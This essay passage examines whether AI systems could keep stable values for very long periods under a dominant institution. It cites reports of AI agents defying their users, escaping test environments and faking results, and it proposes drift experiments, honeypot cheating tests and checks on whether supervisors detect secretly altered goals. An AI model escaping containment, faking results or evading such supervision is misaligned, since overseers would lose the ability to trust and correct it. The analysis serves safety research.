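The July attack was not an isolated case. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But all this evidence comes from particular systems over days or months. It shows that developers can't yet build systems reliable enough for lock-in, but it gives little indication of what a mature technology could do over thousands of years, and even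 less of what endless self-modification would do. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports.

### What patience could buy

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could spend years studying how its AI systems work, because it would have no rivals to overtake it. Even if this care made computing a hundred times more expensive, prices falling at past rates would offset the increase in 8 to 26 years, which is a short delay for an institution meant to last a million years.

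This is a good reply to worries about cost, but it assumes that the institution already exists. Its founders would have to build the first loyal systems while they still had rivals, or agree with those rivals to go slowly. A hidden flaw in those first systems could also survive any amount of later checking, because the same systems would do the checking.

### Measurements and proofs

Drift is easier to test than most very long-term dangers, because people can copy AI systems and run them quickly. Ten thousand copies working at a hundred times human speed for ten years would gain ten million years of experience. If none drifted, and their chances of drifting were independent, the 3/T rule would put the rate below about 3 in 100,000 per century. However, no single copy would have worked for more than a thousand years, so the result would apply only to systems that the institution reset at least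 that often. The copies would also have met only the surprises that the designers of their simulated world thought to include.

Researchers could start with a smaller experiment, giving the same moral dilemmas to copies that had worked for a year and to fresh ones, then comparing the answers. Votes would look more promising if the experienced copies had drifted in different directions, and much less useful if they had all drifted the same way. Drift that appeared within hours would count against relying on resets. Researchers could also offer truly isolated copies a chance to cheat and count how many took it. To test supervision, they could secretly change the goals of some copies and see how often the supervisors noticed.

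A mathematical proof that a system could keep learning and modifying itself without ever losing some important property would be strong evidence against Yampolskiy, though it would cover only that property and only machines that matched the mathematical model. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, shows that no single method can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, apart from properties that all programs have or all lack. But engineers need only one program that they can check, so an impossibility proof supporting Yampolskiy would have to cover even slow, simple systems designed to be easy to check.
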